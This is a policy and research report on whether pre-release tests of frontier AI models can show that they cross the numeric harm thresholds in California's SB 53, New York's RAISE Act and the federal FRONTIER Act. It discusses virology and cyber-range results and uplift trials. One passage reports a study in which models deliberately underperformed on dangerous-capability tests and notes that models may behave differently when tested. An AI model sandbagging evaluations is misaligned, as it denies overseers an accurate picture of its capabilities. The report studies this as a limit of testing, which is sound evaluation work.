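# Can pre-deployment evaluations estimate whether an AI model crosses numeric harm thresholds?

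## What numeric harm thresholds do AI laws set?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, or an outside body working with the developer, runs on an AI model before release. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have written laws and bills about the worst harms that frontier models might cause. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which several American texts put at more than 10^26 operations. Several of the laws and bills define a catastrophe numerically, usually as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

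A week before launch, a developer might know what share of expert biology questions its model answered, how far the model got into a simulated computer network, and that volunteers in a trial did somewhat better with it than without it. None of these results is a number of people harmed or a sum of money. The law that applies to the developer, however, concerns the risk that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. To estimate that risk from the results, the developer would have to work out who might cause such an incident, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, how many people each success would hurt, and how much of the harm the model was responsible for. But the laws require less of developers than their numeric thresholds suggest.

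### Harm, capability and risk

A harm threshold is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or dollars, at which a law or policy treats an outcome as catastrophic. One example is "more than 50 people."

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for testing and safeguarding its models, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. The threshold doesn't specify a death toll, but OpenAI set it to help prevent "severe harm", which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

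A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, usually per year or per activity. For example, a rule might require a plant to have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing more than 50 people (the figures are invented). A risk threshold includes a harm threshold (here, more than 50 deaths) and adds a probability and a period of time.

The relation between them is easy to write down. Let H be the harm from one incident involving the model. A harm threshold fixes a value h. A risk threshold then requires that

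P(at least one incident with H > h during period T) ≤ p.

The left-hand side is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm will exceed a stated amount. Checking a model against the rule requires h, T and p from the rule-maker and an estimate of this probability from somebody else. If the rule-maker supplies only h, there is no p to compare the estimate with.

A harm threshold alone specifies only severity, so it doesn't distinguish between a model with a one-in-twenty chance per year of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people and a model with a one-in-ten-million chance. An estimate made for one severity also doesn't carry over to another. The chance of exceeding 50 deaths is at least as large as the chance of exceeding 5,000, and it may be far larger, so a developer that is satisfied that the risk of thousands of deaths is low may still know little about the risk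 of more than 50.

OpenAI's dollar figure is at least two hundred times California's, and its casualty figure is at least forty times as large. A capability threshold designed to cover events on OpenAI's scale may well cover smaller ones too, since the same abilities often enable both, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How the numbers moved

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first of these bills to reach a governor's desk. The only numeric threshold in its definition of "critical harm" was at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. The definition also included "mass casualties" without specifying a number. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

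Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not object to the size of the figure. He convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its report in June 2025.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the working group's advice and was much narrower. It also introduced a numeric casualty threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, records the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists more than 50 people and the same dollar figure. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

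New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, changed in the same way, but more slowly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An amendment in March 2026 lowered the threshold of 100 people to 50 and removed the prohibition on release, which brought New York's law close to California's on both points.

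Illinois also passed a frontier-model bill in 2026, shortly before members of Congress released a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three state laws impose similar duties. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' commentary *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* groups them as laws on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with total liability capped at between $1 million and $3 million.

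The federal draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

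Two newer federal proposals, as described in the sources below, rely on judgement rather than a numeric threshold. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of emergency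 authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", without giving a figure. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three federal proposals was law.

| Text | Status | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Safety protocols, assessment before release, bar on release at unreasonable risk |
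| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Replaced | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Publication, incident reports |
| California SB 53, as enacted | Law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publication, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Publication, incident reports, bar on release at unreasonable risk |
| New York RAISE Act, after March 2026 | Law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publication, incident reports |
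| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Since revised | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publication, incident reports, audits, outside assessment of whether mitigation is "acceptable" |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Company policy | Thousands (death or grave injury) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Choice of capabilities to track and safeguard |

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

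The New York and federal texts draw heavily on California's wording. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the enacted California text in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law defines "catastrophic risk" rather than catastrophe itself, and the definition has several parts that must all hold.

The act describes the risk as "foreseeable and material" instead of giving a probability. Elsewhere in law, a foreseeable harm is roughly one that a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate, and a material fact is one significant enough to matter to a decision. Neither word has a numerical meaning, and the act defines neither. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 51 deaths is surely material. Whether a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance is material is for the developer to judge first, and perhaps eventually a court.

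The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition therefore covers risks from models that the company uses only internally and models stolen from its servers, as well as models released to the public. A test of how a model behaves when ordinary customers use it with its safeguards on covers only some of these risks.

Next, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker requirement than causing it. This raises a problem of attribution, which a later section covers. The law therefore uses "material" twice in one sentence, for the likelihood of the harm and for the model's share in it, and gives no number for either.

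The casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet it. The Assembly committee's synopsis overstates this threshold as "more than 50 deaths" because it leaves out injuries. The dollar threshold counts only damage to, or loss of, property, including intangible property. Late amendments excluded losses in the value of equity, as the committee's September analysis notes. If a cyberattack reduced a company's market value by $20 billion but destroyed $300 million of property, only the $300 million would count.

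All of the harm must arise from "a single incident". The July draft was broader and covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so many small harms with a common source might have qualified.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is providing expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

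Two texts with identical numbers can require different evidence because they define the harms differently. The second item in California's enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas the equivalent list in the July version included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". On a plain reading, if a criminal gang closely directs a model through an intrusion and causes $5 billion in damage, the enacted item doesn't apply, but it does apply if a model causes the same damage on its own. An experiment on how much a model helps human hackers would therefore measure something that California's definition mostly leaves out. The FRONTIER Act's July text does cover such help, because it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons with which a model might assist. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance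 "that is not publicly available", which is a different test because expert-level help may be public and elementary help may be secret.

Finally, the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The most important exclusion covers information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The act defines a foundation model as a broadly trained general-purpose model, with no minimum computing power. The exclusion for public information sets a baseline for measuring a model's effect, namely the situation without the model. The Assembly committee ties the definition to the working group's advice that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what earlier technologies already made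 possible.

Researchers who study marginal risk usually compare a new model with everything else a person could use, including rival models. California's exclusion covers information from textbooks, websites and search results, but not from other AI models. If five competing chatbots already give out a piece of dangerous information and no other source does, the developer of a sixth cannot rely on the exclusion. There is a sensible reason for this, since otherwise each developer could point to the others. But a study showing "no uplift over existing models" does not settle whether the exclusion applies.

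SB 53 specifies h from the formula above, in two versions, with detailed instructions about which incidents count. It sets no T, so the definition treats a risk that will take one year to materialise the same as one that will take fifty, as long as both are foreseeable and material. It also describes likelihood with an adjective instead of giving a number for p. SB 53 therefore sets a harm threshold with a qualitative condition on likelihood, but no numerical risk limit that a developer could prove it had met.

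### What the numbers trigger

In California the figures determine what developers must write about and report. They do not by themselves stop any release.

A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

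The phrase about capabilities shifts the law's focus from harm to what a model can do, so a developer can comply without ever estimating a death toll. The company picks its own capability thresholds, tests whether the model has crossed them, and reports the result. The 50 people and the $1 billion define the kind of event the thresholds are supposed to be about, and "could pose" requires only a plausible account of how the harm could happen, not an estimate of its likelihood. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the Assembly committee acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Two companies can therefore use different measures in their reports and both comply with the law.

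Earlier drafts would have gone somewhat further. According to the committee's first analysis, the July 2025 version required a developer whose deployment would pose a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for deploying anyway and the limitations of the assessments behind the decision. The developer's published protocol also had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. Committee amendments at that stage added annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted law has none of these requirements. None of them would have forced a developer to estimate a probability, but explaining why it deployed despite a catastrophic risk would have meant describing, at least in words, how large it thought the risk was.

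The thresholds also matter after an incident. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is a critical safety incident, which a frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The thresholds are much easier to apply at this stage because people can count casualties and assess damage, though they still have to establish how much the model contributed. Some incidents must be reported even if they harm 50 people or fewer. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and loss of control of a model are both reportable if they injure one person.

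The thresholds also affect employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A safety researcher considering such a report has to form some view on whether the danger is as large as the definition of catastrophic risk requires, from the same test results everyone else has.

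SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. They apply when a developer fails to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its own framework, and they do not depend on the size of any harm. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would presumably cover an honest estimate of the chance of 50 deaths, but a developer's lawyers may still see little to gain from volunteering a number the law does not require.

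SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act attached heavier consequences to their figures. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to keep the results. Both bills barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk". This is closer to a risk threshold, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and that decision determines whether the model is released. But neither bill specified what probability of mass casualties would be reasonable. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act removed its ban on release.

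The FRONTIER Act's July text comes closest to requiring an estimate. It would create licensed private assessors, called independent verification organizations, to review developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The assessors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

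Taken literally, that means weighting each possible harm by its probability and comparing the total with the expected benefit. This would require a probability for the 50-death event, an estimate of how many more than 50 people it might kill, and a value for the benefits on a comparable scale. The July text gives no method for any of this. A licence applicant would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and a Commerce Department official would decide whether the plan was adequate. The bill's "risk thresholds" are the lines a developer uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, so they are capability thresholds in this report's terms.

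Hashim and colleagues report that, as of early December, all three federal proposals would let the government stop dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which ties such a power to an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). When a law only requires developers to publish a document, a vague link between test results and the harm threshold makes that document vague. A developer has a stronger reason to contest the link if an agency can use it to block a release, and the agency will need evidence of how likely the harm is, as well as how severe it would be.

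### Why 50, and why $1 billion?

No public explanation of either figure is known. The September analysis of SB 53 lists the amendments that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including the higher revenue cut-off and the removal of the audits. As expected, the list omits the change from 100 people to 50, since a lower count widens the definition. The committee's appeal to marginal risk explains the scenarios and exclusions, but it would justify a threshold of 20 or 500 people equally well.

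Later texts repeat these figures, but that is weak evidence that the figures are right. The FRONTIER Act's definition repeats California's sentence structure along with its numbers, which suggests copying rather than a separate analysis. Copying makes sense because a company that operates nationally would rather face one definition than four. A round number also works well enough when legislators only want to show that a law is about disasters and not everyday product faults. Whether the threshold is 50 or 100 matters little for that purpose, but it matters more if a regulator has to decide whether a particular model crosses it.

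Legislators took more care over the numbers that determine who is regulated than over the harm thresholds. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, and to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power and revenue do reasonably well on those criteria. The definition of catastrophic risk would do badly on all of them, but the review does not cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Department could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, taking account of inflation and other factors. The text has no such provision for the $1 billion damage threshold, which would lose value every year through inflation.

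## What do dangerous-capability tests show before release?

Under SB 53, each large developer chooses its own capability thresholds and tests its models against them. Most of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm. Developers run many of these tests themselves and give outside organisations early access to run others, often on a tight schedule. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

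### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of a few hundred questions. Testers mark the model's answers against a key and usually compare its score with human experts' scores. This tests knowledge and reasoning, but not the ability to carry out a plan.

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line, web search or scientific software, and has to work through many steps alone. One of SecureBio's tasks is to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper about it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

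For hacking, testers also use simulated networks known as cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds ranges with chains of weaknesses that a model has to exploit in order. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Finishing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because the steps follow a fixed order, AISI can record how far a model got before it stopped.

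In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely to look for dangerous help that a fixed test would miss. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. They gave no score, but judged that the model tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, so it would probably be of limited use to novices but might still help people with experience.

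None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants.

### How companies compare results with their thresholds

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what broad route, and where AI would help. From that, it derives thresholds that should show when a model is capable enough to "meaningfully pose" the risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Most test results are numbers, and no score corresponds exactly to "many" systems or a "hardened" target, so someone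 at the company has to judge from the results as a whole whether a model has reached the threshold.

Preliminary tests in the summer of 2026 were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model met the Critical threshold. After more tests, the company announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that it now believed the model did. The classification required stronger safeguards. It describes what Astra can do, but includes no probability of an attack or estimate of damage. The definitions may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

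Anthropic also applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because its tests no longer allowed it to clearly rule out a dangerous capability. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, those safeguards applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that capable.

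Google DeepMind comes closest to using a pass mark. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes "early warning" evaluations, each with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the capability level the company is worried about. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company still has to investigate further and judge whether the model has reached the capability level itself.

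### Why a score is a lower bound

Capability tests are better suited to ruling dangers out than to measuring them. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires solving laboratory problems. If a model can't help with those problems, it adds little to the danger by that route, however many malicious users it has. If it can help, one condition for a disaster is met, but the test doesn't show whether the others are, such as whether anyone with the necessary materials wants to try.

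The catch is that a low score may reflect the testing and not the model. Suppose testers find that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. As long as the tasks were fair, the model can do at least that well. But it might have solved 60% with clearer instructions, more computing time or better software around it. Let s be the best score that any tester has obtained, and c the best score that anyone could obtain from the same model. Then

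c ≥ s.

To rule out a danger, a developer needs an inequality that runs the other way. It has to argue that

c ≤ s + g,

where g is the most that better methods could plausibly add, and that a model scoring s + g still couldn't do the dangerous thing. No test measures g. Developers get a feel for it by trying hard: they remove the safeguards, give the model good tools and a large budget, and watch whether the score is still climbing when the budget runs out. When experienced testers do all this and the model still gets nowhere, a low score is strong evidence.

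Tests can fall well short of showing what a model can do, though. The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) then closed the gap between the models. The original ranking therefore didn't show the limit of what the other 17 could do, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. The same thing can happen after a release, when many more people can improve the harness than worked on the test.

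Small samples can also cause testers to miss a capability. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 20 attempts on average (an invented figure), ten test runs will all fail about 60% of the time, and the testers will record a score of zero. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

In December 2024, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han published a formal model of dangerous-capability testing in which testers try to track a danger that grows over time. The testers' estimate of the danger can be biased, or it can lag, so that they find out late that AI has crossed a threshold. They attributed these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between laboratories. At the time, the main worry was detecting when AI was approaching a threshold. Two years later, developers often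 have to deal with models that already outperform experts.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or score lower than it could. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly only on dangerous-capability questions. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on harmless ones stayed roughly the same. This shows that selective underperformance is possible, though it is easier to produce with instructions than without them. The lower bound c ≥ s still holds, because a model that hides some of its ability can do at least what it showed. The argument for a small g is weaker, because it assumes that the testers got close to the model's best effort, and extra tools and computing time don't help much if the model is holding back.

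### Ruling out became harder once models passed the experts

While models scored well below experts, developers could argue that the models knew less than people who could already do this work. In biology, they can mostly no longer make that argument. The research group Epoch AI found that models had rapidly saturated most of the published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, meaning that scores were so close to the top that the tests no longer separated a capable model from a more capable one. Models mostly scored below experts on these tests in early 2023 and later scored clearly above them.

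A developer can still argue that an expert-level model lacks something else an attacker needs, such as the ability to plan a long project or guide a beginner through hands-on work. But the developer then has to test for that, and such tests are slower and harder to score than a question set. OpenAI's recent evaluations are moving in this direction. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have seen the answers. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample on which to base a safety decision. Another evaluation, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone, using harmless organisms.

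Models are also reaching the top of cybersecurity tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on that model's launch, gives results for ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The model scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version that testers rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The first score shows that the model reached the top of the test, but not how far its ability extends beyond it. The second is more informative, but later models will presumably reach the top of the rebuilt test too.

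Models can also reach the maximum score on short tasks but not on harder ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reports that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. So by autumn 2026, the case for ruling out the worst attacks rested on a few hard tests.

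### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge that scientists usually learn from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each question describes a problem with an experiment, and the model has to identify the cause or decide what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts with an average of almost six years of graduate-level research experience wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

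For the human comparison, virologists answered only questions in areas where they had said they were expert, and they averaged 22.1%. Each answer key represents what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Models were better at it, perhaps because their training data contains the views of many specialists.

| Model | VCT score | Compared with the virologists |
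|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3, the best model in SecureBio's 2025 results | 43.8% | Above 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | Above all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 54% | Above all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio published the test more than a year after that release, so leading developers could never cite a below-expert VCT score as evidence that the danger was remote.

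The scores in the table aren't perfectly comparable. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes questions the model refused to answer and comes from a variant without OpenAI's biological content filters, so it reflects what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The test may also vary, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, lists 279 questions in the full test instead of 322. The main finding still holds, because 61% is nearly three times the experts' average. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts are less likely to explain the result.

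The safety implications of the rise from 43.8% to 61% are much less clear. SecureBio points out that the VCT does not measure hazardousness, since all the techniques in it are standard ones that scientists use every day for beneficial research. Another objection is that only someone who already knows a good deal of virology would get far enough to ask such questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same models can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to get stuck. Finding out whether beginners get that far would require an experiment with beginners.

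People also may not use a capable model that is available to them. In 2025, SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But when asked whether they currently used language models in their work, all of them said no. That has very likely changed since, but the VCT score alone would not have shown that they weren't using language models.

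### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI's results from December 2026 look closer to a real harm because the models carried out simulated attacks instead of answering questions about them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

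AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That result is convincing but not conclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

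In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the headlines presumably refer to a faster run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models were told to gain control of the network's research section and had to work out how to do it themselves. This task closely resembles the second part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

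The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with them on. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to intrusions. One standard Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in setting up the range's router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Other conditions worked against the models, as Zorz reports that AISI thought better supporting software, a larger budget or human steering could each improve the results.

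The lower bound therefore shows only that the two models can compromise this network with safeguards off, nobody responding and that initial access, possibly more cheaply than they did in the test. It doesn't show that they can break into well-defended companies, and how they would perform if a company's staff noticed them in the third hour is unknown. They could do much worse. The initial access may also help explain why AISI saw GPT-6 Astra defeat a hardened network while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though the two testers also used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened".

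### What a dollar figure would still need

The $168 is what an attack cost to run, which is little help in estimating what a victim would lose. To estimate how much money the model might cause people to lose, an analyst would need at least six other things.

| What the analyst would need to know | What Zero Energy provides |
|---|---|
| How many people would use the model to attack | Nothing |
| What they would want, such as ransom, spying or destruction | One goal, which AISI chose |
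| Which organisations they would target | One small, fictional company |
| How well those targets defend themselves | Automated protection, with nobody responding |
| Which safeguards would be in the attackers' way | None, because they were off |
| How much damage each success would do | Nothing, because a run ends when the model gains control |

The harm from an attack depends on the attacker's intent as well as their skill. After taking control of a research network, a spy may copy some files and leave without the company ever noticing, while a criminal could wipe the machines. AISI acknowledges that the test network was also unusual because it ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A success rate from Zero Energy therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a hospital or a bank.

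A test with safeguards off overstates what the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra will do for a customer, by an amount that depends on how often people get around the safeguards. But it is the more realistic test of what the model would do for a thief who has stolen its weights and can strip out its refusals. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both cases, so a developer would need an estimate for each and some idea of how likely a theft is.

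AISI tested the models alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The result is therefore more relevant to California's cyberattack scenario than to the FRONTIER Act's broader one, which includes help to human attackers. Attack-pathway models estimate losses from scores like these, but the quantities that the test does not measure must come from other sources.

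## What have uplift studies measured?

Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether beginners can put a model's knowledge to use. The studies compare people who have access to a model with a control group who don't. Most have been in biology, where the worry is that models could give beginners abilities that used to take years of training.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and internet access, but only one also gets AI models. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other, at least if the groups are large. A determined beginner can learn a great deal from textbooks, videos and forums, and without a control group, researchers would credit the model with all of that learning.

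The researchers should also choose the main outcome before they start, and ideally register it publicly. A long experiment produces dozens of results, and the group using the model will do better on a few of them by chance. A team that chose its main outcome after seeing the data could nearly always find one that favoured the model.

Let p_M be the share of people who succeed with a model and p_C the share who succeed without one. The usual measure of uplift is the ratio

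R = p_M / p_C.

If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, R is 2. R is also 2 for rates of 1% and 2%, or 40% and 80%, so it is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Some studies instead report a ratio of odds, where the odds for a success rate p are p / (1 − p). The two ratios nearly agree when success is rare. But for rates of 40% and 80%, the odds ratio is 6, and a reader who mistook it for R would greatly overestimate how much the model helped.

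Because the volunteers are only a sample, researchers also give a range around the ratio, usually a 95% interval. Roughly, this range contains the values for the true ratio that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with the model making no difference.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biology, ran the largest uplift study in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together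 model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The 77 people in the model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team had registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome in advance.

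| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

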